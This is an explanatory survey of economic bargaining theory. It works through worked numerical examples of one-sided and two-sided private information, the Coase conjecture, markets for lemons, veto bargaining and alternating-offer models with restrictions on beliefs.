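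A seller who could fix her prices in advance would usually want to give up her later offers. Dilmé shows that if she was no more patient than the buyer, she would make only one offer, however many rounds the rules allowed. If she is more patient, she may want to charge different prices at different times. Dilmé credits Fudenberg and Tirole with a similar result. For instance, if q is 0.5 and the buyer's discount factor is 0.3, the seller can open at 2.4 and then ask 1, which earns her 1.65, more than the 1.5 from a single offer at 3.

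The fixed last round is the least natural part of these games. After the buyer has twice refused a price of 3, the seller knows that the good is worth 1 to the buyer and nothing to herself, but the game ends without a sale. Fudenberg and colleagues accept this criticism and show how similar behaviour can arise without a fixed end. In their example, each of many possible buyers values the good at 1/32, 1 or 2.5, with equal probability. The seller may bargain for as long as she likes or move on to another buyer after a delay, and the discount factor is 1/2. She asks 1.75, then 1, and then moves on, because a buyer who has refused both prices would pay at most 1/32.

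### When the seller has a secret too

Suppose the seller's cost is either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Let q be 0.2 and both discount factors 0.9. A single offer would realise all the gains from trade, because a seller with a cost of 0 would ask 1 and one with a cost of 2 would ask 3. Two rounds would also realise all the gains if the buyer knew her cost, because she would ask the same prices and he would accept in the first round whenever a trade was worthwhile.

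If the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, the second round gives a low-cost seller a reason to bluff. She can open at a high price, as if her cost were 2, and still lower the price to 1 if he refuses.

A seller whose cost is 2 asks 3 in the last round and gains 1 if she sells. That is worth 0.9 today, so she will not open with a price below 2.9 if the buyer might accept it. Suppose she opens at 2.92. A high-value buyer gains 0.08 by accepting. If he refuses and her cost is 0, he can buy for 1 next round, which is worth 1.8 to him today. If her cost is 2, he gains nothing by waiting. He should therefore accept only if he thinks the probability of a low cost is at most 0.08/1.8, or about 4.4 per cent.

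If he always accepted, a low-cost seller could open at 2.92, come down to 1 after a refusal, and earn

0.2 × 2.92 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.30,

which is more than the 1 she gets by asking 1 at once. But if every low-cost seller did this, he would put the probability of a low cost at 50 per cent and refuse. She would then sell at 1 a round late, earning 0.9.

In equilibrium, the low-cost seller bluffs just under 5 per cent of the time, and high-value buyers accept a price of 2.92 about 25 per cent of the time. At those frequencies, the seller is indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing, and the buyer between accepting and refusing. Although bluffs are rare, a high-cost seller waits a round in three quarters of the cases in which she could have sold at once. The total loss is small here because it is mostly one round's delay in trades that create a gain of only 1. The gains average 0.79, compared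 with 0.80 when the buyer knows her cost.

Bluffing is most profitable when few sellers have a reason to do it. If only 4 per cent of sellers had the low cost, those sellers could all open at 2.92 and every high-value buyer would accept, because the chance of a lower price would be too small to justify waiting. At q = 0.5, a low-cost seller has no reason to bluff, since she would open at 3 even if the buyer knew her cost.

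In Cramton's model, a seller whose cost the buyer doesn't know can keep making offers indefinitely. Delay can signal a high cost because a low-cost seller gains more from a sale and loses more by postponing it. She may therefore not want to copy a high-cost seller's price, which few buyers will accept.

### Why there are many equilibria

The opening price of 2.92 was only one possibility. In other equilibria, the high-cost seller could open at 2.95 or any other price from 2.9 to 3, with slightly different frequencies of bluffing and acceptance. She could also open at a price that nobody accepts and make all her sales in the second round. Each equilibrium depends on how the buyer interprets prices he does not expect, and Bayes' rule allows more than one interpretation. If he expects 2.92 from a high-cost seller, he may take 2.95 as a sign of a bluff and refuse it, but he may refuse 2.92 for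 the same reason if he expects 2.95.

This problem does not arise when only the buyer has a secret. He then learns nothing about the seller from her price, and her prices and earnings are the same in every equilibrium unless q is exactly at one of the boundaries. Fudenberg and colleagues explain why the buyer's expectations cannot be self-fulfilling in games of this kind. If he becomes more willing to accept high prices, a refusal is stronger evidence that his value is low, so the seller becomes more willing to lower her price. That gives him a reason to hold out again. The argument fails if she can go elsewhere, because a refusal may then lead her to leave instead of lowering her price.

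Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015) cite Fudenberg and Tirole's game as early evidence that private information on both sides can produce a vast number of equilibria, even with only two rounds. The game was small enough for Fudenberg and Tirole to describe them all. But having several equilibria limited what they could predict, because a change in the cost of delay can alter both what happens within an equilibrium and which equilibria exist.

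The rule that high-value buyers accept first holds whether or not the seller has a secret, because the proof allows for any expectations about future prices. When only the buyer has a secret, the seller never raises her price after a refusal, but she may if she has one too. For example, a high-cost seller may open at 2.92 and then ask 3, because the first price includes a small discount for agreeing early that she has no reason to offer in the last round.

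A higher cost of delay can now help the seller as well. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best equilibrium for a high-cost seller is one in which she opens at 3 and high-value buyers accept 24 per cent of the time. If they accepted more often, low-cost sellers would copy her. She earns about 0.185 on average. Now suppose the seller's discount factor is known to be 0.5, whatever her cost, while the buyer's stays at 0.9. A low-cost seller who opened at 3 and then came down to 1 would earn at most

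0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1,

which is no more than she gets by asking 1 at once. There is then an equilibrium in which she never bluffs and every high-value buyer accepts 3 in the first round. The high-cost seller earns 0.2 and the low-cost seller still earns 1. Being known to be impatient makes the high-cost seller's price believable, although the worse equilibria, in which buyers refuse it, still exist.

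## Repeated offers by the side without the secret

If there is no fixed last round, a seller who has held out at a price of 3 will eventually lower it, and a buyer who foresees this has more reason to wait.

Suppose again that the good costs the seller nothing and that the buyer's value, v, is evenly spread between 0 and 1. The seller names a price in every round until the buyer accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. If both sides know v, or neither does, the buyer gains nothing by waiting, so the seller still gets the whole gain from trade in the first round.

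If only the buyer knows v, a single offer earns her 1/4. The right to make further offers costs her most of that.

### How the price falls

Nancy Stokey worked on this example in 1981, and Joel Sobel and Ichiro Takahashi in 1983. Buyers with higher values accept earlier, so after any number of refusals the seller believes that v is evenly spread between 0 and a lower maximum, h. Each round is therefore a smaller copy of the one before. This suggests an equilibrium in which the seller always asks for a fixed fraction γ of h, and buyers with values above βh accept.

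A buyer whose value is exactly βh has to be indifferent between paying γh now and paying γβh next round:

βh − γh = δ(βh − γβh).

Now take the seller. If h were slightly higher, the extra buyers at the top would buy at once for γh. Her expected profit therefore rises at the rate γh as h rises, and adding this up from zero gives γh²/2. (This counts the profit from the start of the game, when h is also the probability that the talks get this far.) If she lowers the price until buyers with values down to k accept, she has to ask (γ/β)k, so she chooses k to maximise

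(γ/β)k(h − k) + δγk²/2.

The best k has to equal βh, which requires 1 − 2β + δβ² = 0, so β = (1 − √(1 − δ))/δ. Putting this into the buyer's condition gives the opening price, when h is 1:

γ = √(1 − δ)(1 − √(1 − δ))/δ.

With δ = 0.9, the seller opens at 0.24 and buyers with values above 0.76 accept. She then cuts her price by 24 per cent each round, first to 0.18. The table shows what happens when she makes offers more often, with interest at 10 per cent a year.

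| Offers | Opening price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Share of possible gains | When half of all buyers have bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 75% | at once |
| About one a year (δ = 0.9) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 88% | after 2 years |
| Weekly | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.47 | 98% | after 16 weeks |
| Daily | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.49 | 99% | after 6 weeks |

With daily offers, the seller opens at 1.63 per cent of the highest value. The two sides realise nearly all the gains from trade, but the buyer gets almost all of them. The opening price is roughly √(1 − δ) of the highest value, so making offers four times as often halves it. A seller who can hold each price for a year still earns about half of what she would from a single offer.

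A distant deadline helps the seller a little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) computes the prices for the same example with δ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 rounds. She opens at 0.115 and earns 0.058, compared with 0.091 and 0.045 without a deadline.

### The Coase conjecture

Ronald Coase had predicted this outcome in 1972, when he considered how the US government might sell federal land. As the only seller, the government could set a high price and sell part of the land. It would then want to lower the price to sell some of the rest, and lower it again to sell more. Buyers who expected these cuts would wait for them instead of paying the high price.

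Coase considered many buyers, but the same mathematics describes one buyer whose value the seller doesn't know. In bargaining theory, the Coase conjecture is that as the time between offers shrinks to zero, the opening price falls to the lowest value the buyer might have and the delay before a sale disappears. If some possible values are below the seller's cost, the price falls to her cost instead. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-Horizon Models of Bargaining with One-Sided Incomplete Information*, showed how to solve the game with no final round when the buyer's value is certain to exceed the seller's cost. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, proved the conjecture for general distributions of values.

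Wolitzky sketches the argument for the case in which the buyer's lowest possible value equals the seller's cost. Suppose that throughout the first month the seller still expects to earn at least π from the rest of the talks. If she makes offers often enough, the month contains so many rounds that in at least one of them the chance of a sale is at most some small η. She could skip that round's price and ask the next one instead. All her later profit would then arrive one round sooner, which is worth one round's interest on π.

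Her only loss is that a few buyers who would have paid the skipped price now pay slightly less. The difference can't be more than one round's interest on the highest value, because otherwise those buyers would have waited for the lower price. Skipping the price is therefore profitable if π is more than η times the highest value. Frequent enough offers make η arbitrarily small, so π must be close to zero.

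This argument assumes that a buyer who would accept next week's price next week will also accept it today. This holds in a stationary equilibrium, where the buyer's decision depends on the current price and not on earlier ones. Whether the equilibrium must be stationary depends on whether there is a gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's lowest possible value.

### Why the talks end when there is a gap

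As in the two-round game, the buyer values the good at 3 with probability q and at 1 otherwise. The good costs the seller nothing, and δ is 0.9. There is a gap of at least 1 between the buyer's value and the seller's cost.

The seller never asks less than 1. Suppose the buyer thought she might one day ask as little as 0.8. A buyer with the low value could gain at most 0.2 by waiting, which is worth 0.18 today, so even he would accept any price below 0.82. The seller would therefore never have to ask less than 0.82. The same reasoning then raises this minimum to 0.838, and so on up to 1.

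If q is below 1/3, she asks 1, which the buyer is sure to accept, and the talks end. She could not earn more even if she could commit to all her prices in advance. Because she is no more patient than the buyer, she would then make only one offer, and the best single offer at this q is 1.

The rest of the equilibrium follows by working backwards, now from a belief rather than a date. Suppose four buyers in seven have the high value. If the seller asks 1.2, all four buy, and the other three buy for 1 a round later. She earns 4 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.5. She could instead open at 1.38. High-value buyers are indifferent between paying that now, 1.2 next round and 1 the round after, and in equilibrium 2.5 of the four accept. High-value buyers then make up a third of those who remain, so each remaining buyer is worth an average of 1 to her next round. She again earns 2.5 × 1.38 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 7.5. If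 more than four buyers in seven have the high value, she prefers the longer sequence.

| Probability of the high value | Prices in successive rounds |
|---|---|
| below 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.57 | 1.20, 1 |
| 0.57 to 0.74 | 1.38, 1.20, 1 |
| 0.74 to 0.86 | 1.54, 1.38, 1.20, 1 |

At q = 0.8, a seller who can make only one offer would ask 3 and earn 2.4 on average. If she can keep making offers indefinitely, she opens at 1.54 and earns 1.27. This is the only equilibrium outcome unless q is exactly at one of the boundaries, and stationarity follows from the model rather than being assumed.

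More patience lengthens the sequence only up to a point. Ausubel and colleagues give a formula for the limit. For these values, the limit is the smallest whole number N with 1.5^N × (1 − q) ≥ 1. At q = 0.8, the talks never last more than four rounds, however close δ is to 1. If the seller can make an offer every day, the talks end within four days, and no high-value buyer will pay much more than 1 to save so little time.

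If the seller is 99.9 per cent sure that the buyer's value is 3, the talks can last at most 18 rounds, and with daily offers and 10 per cent interest she opens at about 1.01. If she were completely sure, she would ask for 3 and get it. A doubt of one in a thousand lowers her opening price by nearly two thirds, because the buyer loses almost nothing by pretending to be the rare type.

### Why there may be no last round without a gap

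If buyers' values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the seller's cost is zero, the gains from trade can be arbitrarily small. The seller never asks for zero, since a slightly higher price would earn her something. Every positive price is too high for some buyers, so a sale is never certain. The bargaining therefore has no last round to work backwards from.

Gul and colleagues found that the uniform example has infinitely many other stationary equilibria, with different prices and profits. All of them satisfy the Coase conjecture, so the differences are small when offers are frequent. But in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) proved that with non-stationary equilibria, as the time between offers shrinks, the seller can earn anything from zero to the profit it would make if it could make only one offer.

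Suppose the seller opens at 1/2 and then lowers the price by 1 per cent a year, with weekly offers and 10 per cent interest. Waiting for such small cuts is hardly worthwhile, so buyers with values above 0.55 accept at once, and the others buy gradually over many years as the price falls. She earns about 0.248 on average, almost as much as the 0.25 from a single offer and twelve times as much as in the stationary equilibrium.

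The seller keeps to this plan because if she ever cut the price faster, the buyer would conclude that she will behave as Coase predicted, and from then on he would accept only the low prices of the stationary equilibrium. When the highest remaining value is h, continuing with the slow plan is worth about 0.076h² to her, compared with 0.021h² for abandoning it.

The slow cuts are essential. If she planned to ask 1/2 forever, every buyer with a value above 1/2 would buy at once and she would expect no further sales. Buyers would know that she then had nothing to lose by lowering the price.

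When there is a gap, no such threat is available because the equilibrium is unique and the players have no worse one to switch to. Raising the lowest possible value from 0 to 0.001 is enough to rule out the slow plan.

Economists disagree about whether to take these equilibria seriously. Ausubel and colleagues compare assuming stationarity to banning retaliation in a repeated prisoners' dilemma, where the threat of punishment for cheating can sustain cooperation. Theorists study repeated games largely because of such effects, so they object to assuming them away. However, the slow plan requires a strong assumption about the buyer's expectations, since a small price cut has to convince him that the price is about to collapse.

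Gul and colleagues consider the case without a gap the relevant one, because a monopolist who can't commit will keep selling until she reaches buyers who value the good at no more than it costs her. If they are right, the theory's sharpest prediction applies to the case with a gap, which is less common.

*Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) finds a similarly wide range of outcomes for a broker who sells data to producers. With simple contracts, the broker's possible profits range almost up to what the broker would earn with full commitment. If the broker can offer a complete menu of qualities and prices at once, the inability to commit makes no difference, whatever the discount factor. The producers then sort themselves in a single round, so the broker does not need delay to tell them apart.

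### When the secret is about quality

Here the seller holds the secret and the buyer makes all the offers. If the secret concerns only her cost, the earlier results hold with the roles reversed, and the buyer soon raises his offer to the highest cost she might have. The outcome can be very different if the secret also affects what the good is worth to him.

Suppose three used cars in four are bad. A bad car is worth nothing to its owner and 1 to the buyer, and a good car is worth 2 to its owner and 3 to the buyer. Every sale would create a gain of 1, so there is a gap. But the average car is worth only 1.5 to the buyer, and the owner of a good car won't take less than 2. The buyer would lose money on average if he quickly raised his offer to 2, as the Coase conjecture would require.

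Raymond Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang worked out what happens as the time between offers shrinks. In this example, the buyer first offers 0.5, and two thirds of the owners of bad cars accept. Half of the remaining cars are good, so the average one is now worth 2 to him and he would break even by offering 2. But he waits to offer it until a payment of 2 is worth only 0.5 in today's money, which takes almost 14 years at 10 per cent interest. If the owners of bad cars expected him to pay 2 any sooner, they would refuse 0.5 and wait.

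The two sides realise 62.5 per cent of the possible gains. If the buyer could make only one offer, they would realise 75 per cent, because he would offer zero, or slightly more, and buy every bad car. When the secret was the buyer's value, further offers recovered most of the sales that a single price had lost. Here further offers reduce the gains, because the owners of bad cars can wait for a higher price.

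Some of this delay serves no purpose. Ausubel and colleagues point out that all the owners of bad cars could sell for 0.5 at the start, and good cars could sell for 2 after the same delay. No owner would be worse off and the buyer would gain. But the buyer cannot commit to that plan, because once he had bought every bad car, he would want to buy the good ones immediately.

If at least half the cars were good, the average car would be worth 2 or more to the buyer. He would then offer about 2 almost at once, and the Coase conjecture would hold again. In general, Deneckere and Liang find that delay persists exactly when the buyer's average value is below the seller's highest cost. In that case, no procedure could be fully efficient.

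The result also depends on selling the good whole. *Bargaining over a Divisible Good in the Market for Lemons* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2017) studies a buyer who can purchase it in parts. Each further part may create a smaller gain, as when a pension fund buys mortgage-backed assets to spread its risks. In that case, the buyer can pay a high price for a small part before he is confident about the whole. Sellers of high-quality assets then sell gradually instead of facing a long impasse. The shorter waits also make sellers of low-quality assets hold out for a higher price at the start, and the buyer's profit falls to zero. If later parts create equal or larger gains, being able to divide the good makes no difference.

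The buyer's and seller's values can be linked even when both know the quality of the good. Wolitzky describes a model by William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which a second buyer may arrive during the talks and trigger an auction. The seller's expected revenue from the auction depends partly on the first buyer's secret value, so that value affects how much she gains by waiting. Delay persists in this model too, however quickly she can make offers.

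A single offer is more reliable than these examples suggest. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) identify broad conditions under which a single offer secures at least a fixed share of the possible gains, even when each side knows something that affects the other's value. The share depends on how often sellers receive very pessimistic information or buyers very optimistic information.

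### When the informed side can find an offer too low

Every buyer prefers a lower price, so a seller can't use a low opening price to pick out the buyers with low values. In negotiations over policy, however, a president may find one budget too small and another too large. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning that each side has an ideal outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it.

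Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) show in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that this can let the proposer avoid the outcome the Coase conjecture predicts. Suppose a legislature wants to raise a budget by 100 and can keep sending bills to a president whose ideal increase is either 40 or 60. Each side cares only about how far the increase is from its ideal. A president who wants 40 would sign anything up to 80, because 80 is as far from 40 as no increase is. A president who wants 60 would sign a bill for 100 if it were the only one on offer.

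If the legislature starts at 100 and lowers its offer after each veto, it will eventually offer 80. A patient president who wants 60 will wait for that offer, so the legislature gets little more than 80 whichever president it faces.

It can instead begin with a bill for slightly less than 20. A president who wants 40 signs it, because the next bill would be for 100, which he likes less than no increase. A president who wants 60 vetoes it, because 100 is slightly closer to his ideal. The legislature learns from the veto that he wants 60, so it asks for 100 and has no reason to compromise again. If it thinks that a president who wants 60 is 90 per cent likely, it gets about 92 on average when both sides are patient. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. If the legislature is confident enough that the president wants 60, it may try 100 first and make the low offer only after a veto.

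Ali and colleagues prove a more general result for a continuous range of ideal points. When both sides are patient, and under some conditions on their preferences and on the distribution of ideal points, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer does almost as well as if he could commit to a complete plan. But there can also be equilibria in which he compromises quickly and the veto player gets close to her ideal. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, so Ali and colleagues give political norms an important role.

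Leapfrogging also removes the sudden drop in what the proposer can get. As the chance that the president wants 40 shrinks to zero, the legislature's average result approaches 100, whereas the seller who was 99.9 per cent sure of a high value still got little more than 1. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) adds that a proposer can separate voters in this way when their possible ideal policies are far enough apart, and may then do better by making repeated proposals than by committing to a single one.

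### When the buyer doubts what the seller knows

The Coase conjecture assumes that the buyer knows what the seller knows about the buyer's valuation. Yossi Feinberg and Andrzej Skrzypacz dropped this assumption in 2005 and found that agreement is again delayed, even when offers are very frequent and there is a gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's lowest possible valuation.

Suppose the buyer's value is 3 or 1 with equal probability, and there is a small chance that the seller has found out which. The buyer doesn't know whether she has. If she knows that his value is 3, she has no reason to lower her price to 1. If an uninformed seller cut her price to 1 almost at once, as Coase predicted, a seller who kept her price high for a few days would convince a high-value buyer that she knew his value, and he would agree to pay nearly 3.

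But an uninformed seller could also wait those few days. She would sell for nearly 3 half the time and for 1 otherwise, earning about 2 on average instead of 1. The price therefore can't fall so quickly in equilibrium. A high price becomes convincing only if the seller has held it long enough to make bluffing expensive, and more frequent offers do not shorten that time.

*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) classifies this as delay caused by higher-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the other side believes. It also offers its own explanation for delay, in which absentminded bargainers put off agreement hoping the other side will concede.

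### When the buyer can leave

Wolitzky describes a result by Simon Board and Marek Pycia that implies that having somewhere else to go weakens a buyer's position. In a variant of the uniform example, the buyer can leave at any time and get 0.1 elsewhere.

Suppose some buyers would refuse the current price and stay, and the lowest value among them is v*. The seller will never ask less than v* − 0.1 later, because all the remaining buyers would accept that price. A buyer with value v* can therefore gain at most 0.1 by staying, and he would get it a round late, so he should leave now. The same is true of whichever buyer would then have the lowest value, so nobody stays after refusing.

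A refusal therefore ends the talks, so the seller can charge the price she would choose if she could make only one offer. She asks 0.45, buyers with values above 0.55 accept, and the others leave. The seller and the buyer each gain about 0.20 on average, including the 0.1 the buyer gets if he leaves. With weekly offers and nowhere else to go, the buyer would have gained 0.47 on average. The Coase conjecture depends on low-value buyers staying and waiting for the price to fall.

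### When there are many goods to sell

Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, asks whether selling many goods at once can also protect the seller. The buyer privately knows what each good is worth to him, but with many goods their total value is fairly predictable. A seller who could make only one offer would price the whole lot close to the average total value. In Whitmeyer's model, the seller can offer any packages in every round but cannot commit to later prices.

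Suppose there are 100 goods, each worth 1 or 3 to the buyer with equal probability, and δ is 0.9. If the seller sells each good separately, she first asks 1.2 and then lowers the price to 1, as in the example with a gap. She earns 1.05 per good on average.

Suppose she offers all 100 goods together in the first round and plans to return to separate sales if he refuses. He would pay up to 1.38 now for a high-value good and up to 1 for a low-value good, an average of 1.19. The 1.38 takes into account what he would gain by waiting to buy at 1.2 next round. Across 100 goods, the differences largely cancel out, so nearly every buyer would accept 1.15 per good. Since that is more than 1.05, separate sales can't be an equilibrium.

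A similar argument rules out any equilibrium in which the seller earns much less than 2 per good, the average value. For a given discount factor, her revenue per good approaches 2 as the number of goods grows, and the buyer's gain per good approaches zero.

The Coase conjecture holds again if the seller can make offers often enough. With a fixed number of goods, her revenue falls to 1 per good as δ approaches 1, because a buyer with many high values loses little by pretending that all his values are low. Whitmeyer shows that the outcome depends on how fast the number of goods, K, grows compared with patience. The seller gets nearly everything if K(1 − δ) becomes very large, but only the lowest value for each good if 1 − δ shrinks faster than an exponential function of K.

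Neither result applies in the wide range between these two conditions. With 100 goods, daily offers and 10 per cent interest, K(1 − δ) is only about 0.03, so the theorem does not guarantee that bundling will protect the seller.

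## Alternating offers when one side has a secret

When the seller makes every offer, the buyer can reveal something about his value only by accepting or refusing. If they take turns, the buyer can also make counteroffers, and the seller has to decide what to infer from them.

In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, Rubinstein (1985) studied the case where the secret is one player's cost of delay. The players divide a pie by alternating offers, as in his 1982 game. In the simplest version, each round of delay costs each player a fixed amount. Player 1 makes the first offer, and both players know her cost, c. Only Player 2 knows whether he is weak, with a cost cw above c, or strong, with a cost cs below c.

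Suppose c is 0.10, cw is 0.20 and cs is 0.05. Player 1 would get the whole pie if she knew that player 2 was weak, but only 0.05 if she knew that he was strong. A weak player 2 would therefore like to pass for a strong one, and a strong player 2 needs some way to prove that he is strong.

### Threats that rest on beliefs

Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that player 2 is weak. Binmore and colleagues show that sequential equilibrium then allows almost any division. Player 1 can get any share from 0.10 to 0.95, and both types of player 2 accept that division in the first round.

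In one of these equilibria, player 1 asks for 0.5. If player 2 refuses, she becomes certain that he is weak and expects to get the whole pie on her next turn. She would lose 0.10 by waiting for that turn, so she refuses any offer below 0.9. A strong player 2 who turned down 0.5 would have to concede 0.9 and lose 0.05 to the delay, leaving him with 0.05 instead of 0.5. He therefore accepts, and so does a weak player 2.

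Player 1 can't gain by asking for more. If she asked for 0.6, a weak player 2 would accept, but a strong one would refuse and offer 0.4, which she would accept. Her average gain would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.48, less than the 0.5 she could have had.

The same kind of threat can support a long dispute. Suppose the three costs are monthly and the players make an offer every day. In one equilibrium, for three months each player demands the whole pie, and then they agree on 0.35 for player 1 and 0.65 for player 2. After subtracting the cost of the delay, player 1 and a weak player 2 are left with 0.05 each, and a strong player 2 with 0.50. Neither side offers a compromise sooner, because that would lead to an equilibrium that gives the other side nearly everything. Player 1 learns nothing about player 2 during the three months, and more frequent offers would not shorten the delay.

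Binmore and colleagues exclude some strange beliefs by requiring that player 1 never change her mind once she is certain of player 2's type, and that she learn nothing about him from her own unexpected offers. But she can still conclude that player 2 is weak if he surprises her. Binmore and colleagues call such beliefs optimistic, because player 1 benefits from facing a weak opponent.

### An offer that only a strong player would make

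In the equilibrium with a 50:50 split, suppose player 2 refuses 0.5 and offers 0.35. If player 1 accepts, a weak player 2 gives up 0.35 plus 0.20 for the delay, or 0.55 in total, which is more than if he had accepted 0.5. A strong player 2 gives up only 0.40. The refusal therefore makes sense only if player 2 is strong, yet player 1 concludes that he is weak.

Rubinstein's restriction rules out this inference. If player 2 refuses a demand of a and offers b, player 1 must conclude that he is strong whenever

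a − cw < b < a − cs.

Only a strong player 2 would find an offer in this range worth the delay. A lower offer would benefit both types if player 1 accepted it, so in the simplest reading, she learns nothing from it about whether he is strong.

This is enough to break the 50:50 equilibrium. A strong player 2 can refuse 0.5 and offer 0.31. Player 1 is now sure that he is strong, and she accepts because she expects only 0.05 on her next turn and reaching that turn would cost her 0.10.

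With this restriction, Rubinstein proved that the equilibrium is typically unique and depends on player 1's prior belief. In the fixed-cost version, the thresholds are

- 2c/(c + cw), which is 2/3 in the example;
- (c + cs)/(c + cw), which is 1/2.

| Chance that player 2 is weak | Player 1's opening demand | A weak player 2 | A strong player 2 | Player 1's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | accepts | accepts | 0.05 |
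| 0.6 | 0.20 | accepts | refuses, then offers 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 1 | accepts | refuses, then offers 0.80 | 0.91 |

Player 1 accepts every counteroffer, including an offer of nothing. If the prior probability that player 2 is weak is 0.6, she gets 0.20 from a weak player 2 and loses 0.10 waiting for a strong one, so her average gain is 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08. If the prior is 0.7, she gets the whole pie from a weak player 2, or 0.80 one round later from a strong one, which is worth 0.70 after the 0.10 she loses by waiting. Her average gain is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.91.

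Above the lower threshold, it is worthwhile for player 1 to find out player 2's type. At a prior of 0.4, opening at 0.20 would bring her only 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.02. She does better to ask for 0.05, which even a strong player 2 will concede to avoid another round.

### Why the outcome jumps

At the upper threshold, player 1's average gain rises from 0.10 to 0.90 because of a weak player 2's decision whether to bluff.

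Suppose the prior is 0.7 and player 1 demands the whole pie. Player 2 responds with a counteroffer that either type could have made. Player 1 can refuse it and demand everything again next round, which is worth 0.91 to her, minus 0.10 for the wait, so she refuses any such offer below 0.81. A weak player 2 would therefore have to concede at least 0.81 and would lose another 0.20 by waiting. The total, 1.01, is more than the whole pie, so he accepts her demand immediately.

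At a prior of 0.6, the same plan would be worth only 0.88 to her, so she would accept 0.78. A weak player 2 who bluffed would then lose 0.98 in total, so he would refuse to give up the whole pie. She would have to lower her opening demand to 0.98, which would reduce the value of her plan by 0.02. She would then accept 0.76, and a weak player 2 would refuse any demand above 0.96. Each further step of this reasoning lowers her demand by another 0.02, until she asks for 0.20 and will accept a counteroffer of zero.

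In general, each step changes her demand by

(cw − c) − (1 − πw)(cw + c),

where πw is the probability that player 2 is weak. The first bracket is the advantage that player 1 has over a weak opponent in each round of waiting. The second term is what she loses when her opponent turns out to be strong. If the sum is positive, her demand rises until it reaches the whole pie. If it is negative, her demand falls as far as it can. The two terms are equal when πw is 2c/(c + cw).

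The jump is so large partly because costs are fixed. Even when both players know all the costs, a small difference in costs can decide who gets nearly everything. The thresholds depend only on the ratios of the costs, so shortening the rounds doesn't change them. With very short rounds, player 1 gets almost everything when the prior is above 2/3 and almost nothing when it is below.

Player 1's average gain also depends on who knows player 2's cost of delay. In the middle column of the next table, player 2 doesn't learn his own cost until after the deal, and he cares only about the average cost.

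| Chance that player 2 is weak | Both know his cost | Neither knows it | Only player 2 knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.715 | 1 | 0.91 |

Player 1 does best when neither player knows player 2's cost, because his average cost is above 0.10 in all three rows and he bargains as a weak player would. When only he knows his cost, a weak player 2 can profit from player 1's uncertainty at the two lower priors. But at 0.7, she gains more than she would if both knew his cost, because a weak player 2 can no longer pass as strong, and a strong one has to concede 0.80 to prove he is strong, compared with 0.05 if she knew his cost.

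Bikhchandani (1992) returned to Rubinstein's model with a different restriction, excluding the optimistic beliefs by requiring beliefs after unexpected moves to be monotonic. Ausubel and colleagues note that most work on such restrictions concerns simpler games with a single signal. Theorists had to devise their own restrictions for long negotiations, and these do not all lead to the same prediction.

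### When the secret is the buyer's value

A seller with no costs and a buyer now take turns naming a price, and only the buyer knows his value. A buyer with a higher value loses more by waiting, so he may be willing to offer more for a better chance of agreement, and his offers could therefore reveal his value. But sequential equilibrium again allows many outcomes, because the seller may interpret any unexpected offer as a sign that the buyer's value is high.

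Grossman and Perry's *Sequential bargaining under asymmetric information* (1986) restricts the seller's beliefs with a concept called perfect sequential equilibrium. After an unexpected offer, the seller looks for a group of buyers who would gain from making that offer if she believed it came from exactly that group. If she finds such a group, she must believe the offer came from it.

Under weak assumptions, only one outcome can satisfy this requirement. The seller names a price, and buyers with high values accept it. Buyers with middling values refuse and make a counteroffer, which she accepts. Buyers with low values make an offer that she is sure to refuse, and the two sides start again with a narrower range of possible values. Part of the delay therefore comes from low-value buyers, who have to show that they can't pay even what the middle buyers offer.

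Ausubel and colleagues point out that this equilibrium does not exist if the discount factor is high enough. The concept therefore cannot be applied when the players can exchange offers quickly, which is the case that matters for the Coase conjecture.

In 1988, Faruk Gul and Hugo Sonnenschein approached the problem by restricting strategies as well as beliefs. They studied a buyer whose lowest possible value is above the seller's cost, and they made three assumptions:

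- Stationarity: the players do not change their behaviour as long as the seller's belief about the buyer stays the same.
- Monotonicity: the seller asks for more when the highest value that the buyer might still have is higher.
- No free screening: if the seller would refuse every offer that the buyer is expected to make in a round, she learns nothing from which of them he makes.

The third assumption stops buyers from signaling their values through offers they know the seller will refuse. Without it, one buyer might offer 0.01 and another 0.02, and the seller could treat the difference as a sign of their values.

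Gul and Sonnenschein proved that delay disappears as the rounds become shorter. The chance that the players are still bargaining after any fixed period, however short, such as a day, approaches zero as they make offers more often. Under the three assumptions, therefore, private information about the buyer's value does not explain long disputes, even when the buyer can make counteroffers.

### Why the buyer stays silent

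Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere found in 1992 that the buyer never makes an offer that the seller might accept if the rounds are short enough and there is no gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's lowest possible value. They also assumed stationarity, no free screening, and a seller who does not choose her offers or replies at random.

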